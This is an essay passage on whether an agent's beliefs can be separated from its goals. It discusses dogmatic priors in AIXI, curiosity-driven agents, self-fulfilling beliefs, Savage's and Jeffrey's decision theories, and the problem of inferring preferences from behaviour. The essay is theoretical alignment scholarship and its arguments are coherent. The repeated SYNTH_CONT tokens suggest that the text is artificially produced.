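The seeker and the avoider differed only in their goals, so comparing them couldn't show how much a prior can affect behavior. An agent whose prior contains strong enough expectations may behave the same way under a wide range of rewards. An agent's goal can also shape its beliefs, because it affects which evidence the agent looks for.

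### The dogmatic prior

A learner that only predicts sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right, so experience gradually corrects a poor prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that experience may never correct the prior of an agent that chooses its actions. The agent they study, AIXI, learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about the ones it avoids. An unlucky choice of universal machine, which determines its prior, can therefore permanently ruin its performance.

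Suppose an agent earns 0.1 at every step by following a policy. It assigns a probability of 0.99 that any deviation will reduce its earnings to 0 forever, and 0.01 that deviating will raise them to 1 at every step from then on.

Follow the policy: 0.1 per step

Deviate: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per step

The agent follows the policy and earns 0.1, as both hypotheses predict, so this reward is no evidence for either. After a million steps, its probability for the first hypothesis is still 0.99. If the second is true, the agent is missing nine tenths of what it could earn, and it will never see the evidence that would show this.

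The agent's choice depends on the punishment lasting forever. With 1,000 steps left, following the policy is worth 100 and deviating is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If a failed deviation lost the agent only one step's reward, it could deviate once and return to the policy if the result was bad. That would be worth 0.99 × 99.9 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 108.9, so the agent would deviate.

Leike and Hutter's general construction works in the same way. For any policy that a computer can run, they define an environment that behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. They then mix this environment with the ordinary prior in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can expect at most ε / (1 + ε) from deviating, which is less than ε. It will therefore follow the policy as long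 as it expects more than ε from doing so. They call this the dogmatic prior because the threat of a hell without rewards can make AIXI conform to any ideology.

In one example, an agent earns 1 for each symbol it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third symbol right, although random guessing would get half of them right. AIXI follows the policy because the prior makes it expect to lose future reward if it deviates, so it still predicts well if it cares only about its next reward.

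The dogmatic prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as universal by the usual definition. Leike and Hutter regard the machine behind it as unnatural, but they have no accepted definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate a trusted reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short instructions. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 bits of instructions to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine needs longer instructions to imitate the dogmatic one, but the part that depends on the policy is short if the policy is simple, such as "do nothing". Someone would also still have to choose the reference machine.

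These results weaken one argument for the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong relied on the claim that AIXI pursues any reward signal at least as well as any other agent, up to a constant. Hutter and Shane Legg devised a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If the measure uses a different prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Armstrong's argument therefore needs an AIXI with a suitable prior.

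### When every policy is as good as every other

Under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, an agent has the goal of getting rewards, but its beliefs give it no reason to choose one action over another. Suppose the agent will press a red or a green button once. For every program that rewards red, the prior includes an equally weighted program that rewards green. Both buttons then have the same expected reward, so the agent's choice depends on how its designer told it to break ties. For an agent with two possible actions and a life of m steps, the prior gives equal weight to all 2^m ways of swapping the labels on the actions, so every policy has the same expected reward.

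The construction depends on knowing the agent's lifespan, and it fails if that lifespan is extended without changing the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates both results and adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXI-tl (the version with limited program lengths and running times) from taking any action.

Pareto optimality might offer a way to criticize the results of bad priors without relying on another prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. A similar test ruled out defying the detector when the woman was looking for her grandmother's ring. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses, which seems to count in AIXI's favor.

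Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. If a rival policy does better than a given policy somewhere, the two must choose different actions at some point in some history. There is a computable environment that leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well everywhere. Even a policy of walking into the same wall all day is therefore Pareto optimal. The woman's test could rule something out because it covered only two states of the world, the ring on the left and the ring on the right.

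### Is a dogmatic prior a value in disguise?

A prior can produce the same conduct as a goal. If a builder wants a machine to stack bricks, she could reward it for stacking, or she could give it a small, constant reward and a dogmatic prior for a brick-stacking policy. An observer would see it stack bricks either way. Leike and Hutter prove that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. The builder could therefore get any conduct she wanted from such an agent by changing only its prior.

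Such a prior is also hard to change through experience, as goals often are. Someone who stays in a job she dislikes because she is sure that leaving would ruin her may look devoted to it. Even thirty years in the job won't correct her belief, because she never finds out what would happen if she left.

But a single accident could make the agent in the first example give up its policy. If it deviates and earns a reward of 1, the probability it assigns to eternal punishment falls from 0.99 to 0, because that hypothesis ruled out any such reward. By contrast, a machine whose final goal was to stack bricks could learn that other work earned more reward and still go on stacking.

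The prior also stops keeping the agent on the policy if the policy's expected reward is too low. If that reward falls from 0.1 to 0.005, deviating, with an expected reward of 0.01, becomes the better choice, even though the agent has no new evidence about what deviating would bring. Leike and Hutter make the general point that an agent that expects very little reward from the policy has little to lose by deviating. By contrast, a machine that wanted to stack bricks for its own sake would do so without any reward.

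A stronger reason to deny that the prior is a goal is that agents with the same prior but different goals act differently. AIXI, which tries to maximize reward, follows the policy. An agent that tries to minimize reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, expects 0.1 per step from following the policy and 0.01 from deviating, so it deviates at once. A dogmatic prior can therefore determine what an agent does only if the agent already has a goal.

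The builder's case is different, because she chose the prior for the conduct it would produce, not because she thought deviation led to disaster. The prior expresses her values in the sense that they motivated her choice. This is the motive reading of the slogan, but it applies to the builder and not to the machine, which has a false belief that serves her purposes.

### Goals that decide which evidence arrives

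A slot machine has two arms. The left arm always pays 0.6. The right arm pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and an agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If it has one pull left and wants as much reward as possible, it takes the left arm, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and learns nothing about the right one. If it has two pulls left, it can use the first to find out:

Right arm first, then the better arm: 0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3

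Left arm twice: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

It now does better by exploring. After the first pull, it knows exactly what the right arm pays, while the agent with a single pull still assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. Both agents started with the same prior, have the same objective, and reason correctly.

Changing the objective has a similar effect. An agent that wants as little reward as possible will choose the right arm even with one pull remaining, because it expects 0.5 from that arm and 0.6 from the other. Unlike the reward-seeker, it then learns how much reward the right arm gives.

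In these cases, the goal affects belief only by affecting what the agent observes. Anyone who saw the right arm give a reward of 1 should draw the same conclusion, whatever they hoped for. Wishful thinking, by contrast, changes what someone concludes from the evidence she has. Choosing what to observe can still have a large and lasting effect on belief. If a company tests only the drugs it can patent, doctors will know less about the old, cheap ones, even if the company reports every result honestly.

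AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, which in general isn't often enough to guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible. Researchers have designed agents that explore more. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes one by Tor Lattimore that ignores rewards for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which can shrink over time. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) seeks reward but occasionally explores, with a probability proportional to how much information it expects to gain.

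More exploration isn't always better. Leike and Hutter point out that Lattimore's agent has to take some actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers agents guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, just as a forager who has to try every mushroom will eventually eat a deadly one.

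In the forum thread *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter argues that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without anyone forcing it to. Forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore for a while wouldn't be enough, because some dangerous hypotheses could survive that period and cause a disaster later. For example, a year of experiments might not refute the hypothesis that a harmless lever will become lethal in year ten.

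This seems right, but what counts as exploring sensibly depends on what the agent stands to lose. A person who picks a prior because it leads to the right amount of caution is judging it by how it affects behavior, as the brick-stacker's builder did. The person would have a purely epistemic reason for picking it only if they thought it described how dangerous the world is.

### Curiosity as one more objective

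In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Laurent Orseau proposed an agent that needs no rewards, because its goal is to explore its world completely. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff's method of prediction and AIXI.

One version of this agent measures its uncertainty in bits and tries to reduce it. An even chance between two possibilities is 1 bit of uncertainty, and certainty is 0. Pulling the right arm of the slot machine will therefore remove 1 bit of uncertainty, while pulling the left arm will remove none, so the agent pulls the right arm even with one pull left. Once it knows what the right arm pays, pulling either arm can't reduce its uncertainty further, so it has no preference between them, even if one pays 1 every time.

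Aslanides and colleagues note that, in practice, knowledge-seeking agents differ from the ordinary Bayesian reward-seeker only in their utility functions. A knowledge-seeker can use the same prior and updating rule, with curiosity in place of reward. Wyeth and Hutter also treat knowledge-seeking as one example of the wider class of utility functions that an agent with AIXI's beliefs can have. The wish to learn is therefore optional for an agent of this kind, even though it might seem to be part of any method of learning.

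An agent can also be curious in more than one way. Suppose the slot machine has a third arm, which shows one of four colours at random. One of Orseau's agents seeks surprise, meaning observations it thought improbable. Every pull of the third arm gives it 2 bits of surprise, while the right arm gives 1 bit only once, so it will keep pulling the third arm. An agent that seeks information about which hypothesis is true learns nothing from the colours, since every hypothesis gives them the same probabilities.

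*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the surprise-seeker as distracted by noise. Orseau et al., in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that the information-seeker doesn't count noise as information and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Most people would say the second agent has the better idea of knowledge. But the two agents can share a prior, so the prior doesn't determine which one a designer should build.

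Curiosity is unusual among goals because the agent's prior helps define it. *AIXIjs* (2017) calls knowledge an objective quantity, but only "up to a choice of model class and prior". Two agents whose utility functions are worded identically can therefore value the same action differently. An agent that gives the right arm a 0.99 chance of giving no reward expects to gain only about 0.08 bits from pulling it, while an agent that thinks the chances are even expects to gain 1 bit.

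Suppose a knowledge-seeker has the dogmatic prior from the first example. It expects to learn nothing from following the policy and about 0.08 bits from deviating, so it deviates immediately and finds out which hypothesis is true.

But curiosity doesn't make an agent immune to every dogmatic prior. Suppose obeying the policy also gives the agent access to a library with 5 bits left to learn, and the punishment for deviating is a permanently blank screen. If deviating turns out to be safe, the library stays open.

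Read everything, then deviate: 5 + 0.08 = 5.08 bits

Deviate at once: 0.08 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.13 bits

The knowledge-seeking agent will obey until it has learned all it can from the library, just as a reward-seeking agent will follow the policy until it no longer yields enough reward. Orseau et al. prove that their agent avoids inescapable traps, and here the same caution keeps it obedient for a time.

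### Choosing what to think about

AIXI has unlimited computation and considers every program, whereas people have limited time and have to choose which questions to work on. Suppose two travellers have the same timetable of a thousand trains. An ideal reasoner would know every possible connection as soon as it had read the timetable. The travellers each have an hour to study it, and one wants to reach Leeds and the other Bristol. By the end of the hour, they have different beliefs about the trains, even though they have the same evidence.

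Goals therefore have a wider influence on the beliefs of limited reasoners, affecting which conclusions they draw as well as which evidence they collect. Still, if the travellers share their reasoning, each can check the other's, and wanting to go to Bristol gives neither of them a reason to believe in a train that isn't in the timetable.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that limits on computation make it much harder to separate goals from intelligence. She rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital states as the claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal. She also rejects the opposite view, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks agents don't divide neatly into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as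 intelligence grows. Some parts of an agent change as it thinks more, without converging.

In one argument, she observes that a limited agent can't follow Bayes' rule exactly or have perfectly consistent preferences in a complex world. As it becomes more intelligent, it will tend to become more consistent, partly because people could otherwise exploit it. So some goals go more naturally with some levels of intelligence than with others. For example, if the person with looping preferences among ice creams thinks harder, she may notice the loop and revise a preference. But she can't work out whether to prefer chocolate by doing more of this kind of thinking.

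Another argument uses logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Programs bet on the statements in a market, the prices serve as probabilities, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Their prices can end up almost anywhere, as long as they are consistent with the other prices. These prices resemble values in that no amount of reasoning determines them.

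But it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and their prices keep changing as their relations to other statements emerge. Taylor infers that the procedure doesn't divide into beliefs that converge and something like values that never change. This is good evidence that a well-studied model of limited reasoning lacks a clean division, but weaker evidence about goals, because a price for an undecidable statement about infinite sets isn't a wish for anything. To get from such beliefs to goals, she relies partly on a way of exchanging probabilities for utilities without changing what an agent does. That step depends on whether probabilities and utilities are uniquely defined.

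Taylor also appeals to experience. People who have thought longer about risk are more likely to accept that most of us bet too cautiously, and she takes this as a sign that reflection changes values. She may be right, but people who already found such conclusions attractive may also be the ones who kept thinking about them. She says the arguments on both sides are not mathematically rigorous. Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees from fully aligned, and she adds that it is unclear what question this answers.

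Even if Taylor is right, that gives the goal reading little support. She rejects full convergence because ideal theories of rationality leave open both the utility function and the prior for claims that nobody can test. In a reply to her essay, Wei Dai pointed out that if superintelligent machines needn't all end up with the same values, giving them good ones seems as important as ever. Taylor's arguments do count against the view that a designer could make any limited reasoner more intelligent and be sure that its goals would stay exactly the same.

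### Beliefs that make themselves true

Abram Demski, who studies limited reasoners, has remarked that we lack a good notion of "purely epistemic". Beliefs can affect what turns out true, which is a problem for the natural definition of a purely epistemic system as one that adjusts its beliefs only according to whether they turn out true.

Suppose everyone in a town trusts one forecaster. If she announces a 5% chance that the local bank will fail this month, people leave their money in the bank and the chance is 5%. If she announces 95%, they rush to withdraw it and the chance is 95%. Her expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in both cases. Either forecast is correct once she makes it, so wanting to be accurate gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

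Something else has to settle the choice, though not necessarily a moral value. She could toss a coin, like the scientist who rolled a die to choose between two acceptable options. If she does use her values, they are her own. A forecaster with savings in the bank would choose 5%, and one who had bet against the bank might choose 95%. The example supports Demski's remark for forecasts that people act on, but it doesn't extend to beliefs that have no effect on what they are about, such as an opinion about the mass of Jupiter.

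Demski has proposed a decision theory called FixDT for such cases. As Richard Ngo describes it in the essay *Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, an agent looks for all the sets of beliefs that would be accurate if it held them, then picks the one with the highest utility. This keeps the utility function separate from the beliefs. Ngo objects that an agent would have to find every such set before it could act, and sketches a model in which beliefs, goals and actions are all the same kind of thing.

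In his model, an action is a belief that makes itself true. A person's nervous system responds to the belief "I will move my arm" by moving the arm. For goals, he starts from active inference, a theory on which a goal is a belief that an agent holds with an artificially high probability. His example is a runner with these beliefs:

Probability of winning if she trains: 0.36

Probability of winning if she doesn't: 0.04

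Probability that she will train: 0.25

Her overall probability of winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. Suppose her goal of winning raises that probability to 0.28. One way to make her beliefs consistent again is to raise her probability of training from 0.25 to 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. If believing that she will train makes her train, her goal has changed what she does.

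Ngo objects that a runner who wants to win should simply train, and that the figure of 0.75 depends on an arbitrary starting point. And if her goal sets the probability of winning above 0.36, no amount of training can make her beliefs consistent, so she would have to change her opinion of how well training works, which is wishful thinking.

He therefore replaces the fixed belief with a force he calls a drive, which pulls the probability of winning upwards. Evidence from the runner's past results holds down her estimate of how much training helps, but nothing holds down the probability that she will train, since any value she gave it would be self-fulfilling. The drive can therefore pull that probability close to 1, which raises her chance of winning to nearly 0.36. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limiting case in which drives are vanishingly weak compared with evidence. For any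 other agent, the difference between a goal and a belief is a matter of degree, because the drive also pulls a little on beliefs about the facts.

This may be a good description of people. Ngo uses it to explain why someone can know what is best and still put it off, since she also has to believe that she is a person who acts on such knowledge. He gives the example of a former alcoholic who builds a strong identity around being sober, which helps him stay sober. But Ngo says the model is an informal sketch and lists several open problems, including whether such an agent could reliably find the best set of self-fulfilling beliefs instead of getting stuck with a worse one.

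A related proposal, *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents*, defines an agent's goals as events that she thinks are likely, but only if she acts to bring them about. This definition seems too broad as stated. A runner may expect sore legs only because she plans to train hard, but sore legs aren't her goal.

Drives avoid this problem because the runner's drive pulls on winning, not soreness. But her evidence doesn't determine what drive she has in Ngo's model. Suppose a second runner has the same past results and the same three beliefs, but has promised to let a friend win. Her drive pulls the probability of winning down, so the probability that she will train falls towards 0 and her chance of winning falls towards 0.04. If both drives are weak enough, the runners still agree that training would raise their chances from 0.04 to 0.36. With stronger drives, the first runner may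 come to overrate training and the second to underrate it.

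## Can an agent's beliefs be told apart from its values?

A runner who skips training may doubt that it works, or she may not care about winning. Someone who sees only that she stayed at home can't tell which. The examples so far have stipulated what each agent believes and wants, and the case against the goal reading relies on this because it needs the seeker and the avoider to have the same beliefs and different goals. If an agent's conduct fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, describing the seeker and the avoider this way may be arbitrary.

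### Savage's theorem and the value of a pound

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs lotteries with known probabilities, but Savage started without any. He considered states of the world, outcomes, and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state, such as "£10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't". The derivation has three main steps:

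1. Offer her £10 if it rains or £10 if her train is late. If she prefers the first bet, she thinks rain is more probable.
2. Compare rain with events she considers equally likely, such as the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of them, but not on any 308, her probability of rain is about 0.3.
3. Use these probabilities to measure utility. If an umbrella is exactly as good to her as a 0.3 chance of a bicycle, its utility is 0.3 on a scale where a bicycle is 1 and nothing is 0.

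Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet seven conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The first step assumes that £10 is worth as much to her when it rains as when her train is late. Two of Savage's conditions help by requiring that she rank outcomes the same way in every state and prefer to bet on the same event whatever the size of the prize. But £10 can be better than nothing in every state and still matter more in some states than in others. Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and her choices can't show whether it does.

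In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but money would mean little to him without her. He would therefore rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, and someone inferring his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

Without the assumption, many probabilities fit the same choices. Suppose a farmer can buy a pump, which helps only in a dry summer, or a drain, which helps only in a wet one. Two observers describe her as follows.

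| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dry summer | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the pump if it is dry | 10 | 25 |
| Expected utility of the pump | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of a wet summer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Utility of the drain if it is wet | 8 | 5 |
| Expected utility of the drain | 4 | 4 |

The second observer multiplied the probability of a dry summer by 0.4 and every utility in that state by 2.5, which left the product of probability and utility unchanged. For a wet summer, he multiplied them by 1.6 and 0.625. Both observers will correctly predict every choice she makes among acts of this kind. They disagree about whether she thinks drought is unlikely and would be desperate for water if it came.

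One could try to choose between them by finding something whose value is constant. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, uses an example about currencies to show that this can be ambiguous too. In a simple version, a pound will be worth either two dollars or one dollar next year, and a trader is indifferent between receiving £1 in the first case and £1 in the second. If pounds have a constant value for her, she gives each case a probability of 1/2. But £1 is $2 in the first case and $1 in the second, so she is also indifferent between $2 in the first case and $1 in the second. If dollars have the constant value instead, she gives the first case a probability of 1/3. Both descriptions satisfy Savage's theorem, and each gives a different "unique" probability.

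David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, raises the same difficulty for anyone who defines probabilities as betting odds. Ten dollars wouldn't buy much after hyperinflation, so a person's bets on hyperinflation are a poor guide to how likely she thinks it is. He suggests imagining a different prize, a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. If she is indifferent between getting the planet if there is hyperinflation and getting it with a probability of 0.1, she gives hyperinflation a probability of 0.1. This works for ordinary questions, but he thinks it fails for some abstract ones. If the bet is about how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that is already full of them.

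His clearest example of a value affecting the odds is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with probability p. If eating two chocolates and forgetting them is twice as good as eating one, she should be indifferent when p is 1/3. If the second adds nothing because it repeats the same experience, she should be indifferent when p is about 0.38. Anyone who infers her probability of heads from this choice gets a number that depends partly on how she values repeated pleasures.

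Economists have looked for ways to recover the probabilities when outcomes aren't worth the same in every state. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also ask what a person would prefer if the states had certain probabilities, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with her answers. An interviewer could ask the farmer how likely a dry summer would have to be for the pump and the drain to be equally good. If the first observer is right, she should answer 4/9, because 10 × 4/9 = 8 × 5/9. If the second is right, she should answer 1/6, because 25 × 1/6 = 5 × 5/6. Her answer would show which observer is right, but the interviewer has to trust what she says about an imaginary choice.

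### One ranking, several beliefs

Savage at least treated the things people believe and the things they want as different in kind. Richard Jeffrey, who thought scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, later gave up this distinction. As Schwarz, in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, explains, Savage assigned probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, while Jeffrey assigned both probability and desirability to ways the world might be. The desirability of a proposition is roughly how good it would be to learn that it is true. If A and B can't both be true, Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* gives the rule as:

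Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

Suppose a woman's family will take her to Spain, which she values at 10, or to Wales, which she values at 4, and Wales is three times as likely. "Spain or Wales" then has a desirability of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit this theory. One condition is that if an agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" between them. Bolker (1998), in notes for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, calls this averaging. Something about her probabilities can also be inferred from her preferences. If she finds A and B equally good and C worse, she will prefer "A or C" to "B or C" when she thinks A is more probable than B.

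But her preferences usually don't fix the probabilities completely. Demski (2018), in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, illustrates this with a traveller at a fork in the road. There are two equally probable worlds. In one, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). The traveller hasn't decided yet and gives each path a probability of 0.5.

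Demski, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant, draws each proposition as an arrow. Its horizontal length is its probability, P, and its vertical length is P × V, where V is its desirability. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and desirabilities but not which propositions the traveller prefers. A simpler change has the same effect. Choose a number c and replace P with P(1 − cV) and V with V / (1 − cV). With c at 0.8, the traveller's beliefs and values become:

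| Path and destination | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Left, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Right, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Right, bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the traveller still prefers to go left. Going left now has a desirability of about 0.31, compared with −0.21 for going right. The whole ranking stays the same because V / (1 − cV) increases with V.

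The traveller has very different beliefs under the two descriptions. In the first, the path is unrelated to which world is real. In the second, going left is evidence of being in the world where left leads to the swamp. Demski admits that this correlation is weird, but argues that it follows from Jeffrey's theory and that it is "cheating" for Savage's axioms to rule it out.

The probabilities can be changed only so far. If some possible outcome had a desirability of 2, then 1 − 0.8 × 2 would be negative, and so would its new probability. As Demski points out, this means that only one set of probabilities fits an agent for whom outcomes can be both good and bad without limit. If desirabilities are bounded, several sets will usually fit.

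Demski concludes that probability and utility seem "inextricably intertwined". He finds it somewhat more natural to think of an agent's probabilities as measuring how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world.

One commenter preferred the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which derives the rules of probability from requirements on consistent belief before considering decisions. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem like Bolker's that also treats probability and preference as separate starting points. On either approach, if the traveller considers the path and the world unrelated, the second description of her is wrong. People who start from preferences alone can't recover this fact because they have left it out.

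### Bad reasoners and strange goals

Savage and Jeffrey both assume that an agent's choices are consistent, but people make mistakes, so their choices may not reflect their values. A man who says he wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening may want to quit but have little willpower, or he may want to smoke and be lying about wanting to quit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem formally. They call the complete description of what someone does in every situation a policy, written π. They divide it into a reward function R, which gives her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into conduct. The planner contains all her good reasoning, and also her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair of planner and reward function fits her conduct if

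p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can simply produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation still can't rule out any goal. If the observer picks a goal that fits her behavior and acts on it for her benefit, he can't rule out a result at least half as bad for her as the worst possible mistake.

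Take an agent that always opens the box its detector points to. All these accounts fit:

| How the agent plans | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Chooses well | To find the prize |
| Chooses as badly as possible | To avoid the prize |
| Opens the indicated box whatever it wants | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To open the indicated box, for its own sake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last two degenerate pairs. In one, the planner alone determines what the agent does, and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the other, the reward function determines what the agent does by giving 1 for exactly that behavior and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both parts of the second, so the agent always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and gets −1 for doing what it does.

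Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler accounts, as most people would to rule out these silly ones, makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff did. Suppose the shortest description of a woman's policy takes 1,000 bits. No planner and reward function that together fit her conduct can have a much shorter description, since a short program could run the planner on the reward function and print the policy. "Do what the policy says, and want nothing" needs only a few more than 1,000 bits, so it is close to the shortest possible account.

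A realistic account is probably much longer. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, affects how much people will then pay for things. A full account of their irrationality would have to explain how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle disputed questions, such as which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer. This is plausible, but it holds only for programming languages that are reasonable in some sense, because someone could choose a language in which the realistic pair has a very short name.

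Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function together fit a person's behavior, we can reverse the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The new pair fits equally well and takes only a few more bits to write down. Describing a devoted mother as someone who hates her children but is very bad at harming them is therefore about as simple as the usual description.

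Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Yet people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. If someone runs for a train, misses it and swears, people on the platform will conclude that she wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers can do this only because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

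This gives the judgement reading some support when the method is applied to another person's goals. But an observer can assume that people who swear at departing trains wanted to catch them, even if he doesn't want to catch a train himself. A pickpocket and a guard could share all these assumptions and use them for opposite purposes.

### How much to care about each world

A more radical proposal is that an agent's prior already belongs to its values. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai lists four things that a probability for a possible world might mean:

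1. Only one world is real, and the probability is a belief about which one.
2. All the worlds are real, and the probability is a belief about which one I'm in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the probability is how real each one is.
4. All the worlds are real, and the probability is how much I care about each.

Dai worries that the numbers look arbitrary under all four meanings. A prior should represent total ignorance, but anyone who looked at a Solomonoff prior could work out which universal machine its owner had chosen, and it is unclear where that information came from. He leans towards the fourth meaning because people don't have to justify arbitrary values the way they have to justify arbitrary beliefs. He also concedes that this may only turn a hard problem into one about values.

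A weight affects a decision in the same way whether it measures probability or concern. Suppose a woman loses 20 units of utility if she gets soaked and 1 if she carries an umbrella, and she gives rainy worlds a weight of 0.1. The umbrella prevents a weighted loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than 1, so she should take it. On the usual view, the weight means there is a 10% chance that she will need the umbrella. On Dai's view, some versions of her will get rained on and others will carry an umbrella without needing it, and she gives the first group a tenth of her concern.

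Scott Garrabrant developed this into a complete alternative to Solomonoff's method. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi describes it as caring about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their mathematical laws, which leads to much the same decisions as believing that simple worlds are more likely. Someone who cares more about simple worlds will prepare for what would happen in them. Matolcsi thinks anticipating an event is only this kind of preparation, since it means betting time on thinking through the consequences.

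He accepts the caring view but not Garrabrant's weights. Simplicity appeals to him, but no more than drama, beauty or justice, and he puts only about 0.1% of his initial concern on worlds that matter to him because they are simple. *I like simplicity but not that much* (2014) already expressed a similar doubt in its title.

One commenter asked Dai why, on this view, anyone should care about unpleasant worlds. If no world is more real than another, the commenter argued, he could choose a prior on which everything turns out as he wishes. Dai answered that the commenter presumably does care about the other worlds, and that he has no more reason to change his prior than to rewrite his utility function so that everything is infinitely good. Dai also asked whether the commenter would really start putting all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved that every possible world exists.

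The commenter said he would have to think about it, but added that the things he wished for in his youth hadn't happened. On the usual view, this is evidence that wishing doesn't work. Someone who holds the caring view can say that worlds where wishes come true still matter, but that a person whose wishes have failed isn't in one, so he no longer needs to consider them when making decisions. Matolcsi reasons similarly about drama. A very dramatic world might contain dragons that defy gravity, but he sees objects falling at the same rate, so he probably has little influence over such worlds. After several adjustments like this, using numbers he admits are made up, he estimates that only about 1% of his influence on what he values comes from worlds he cares about for reasons other than simplicity.

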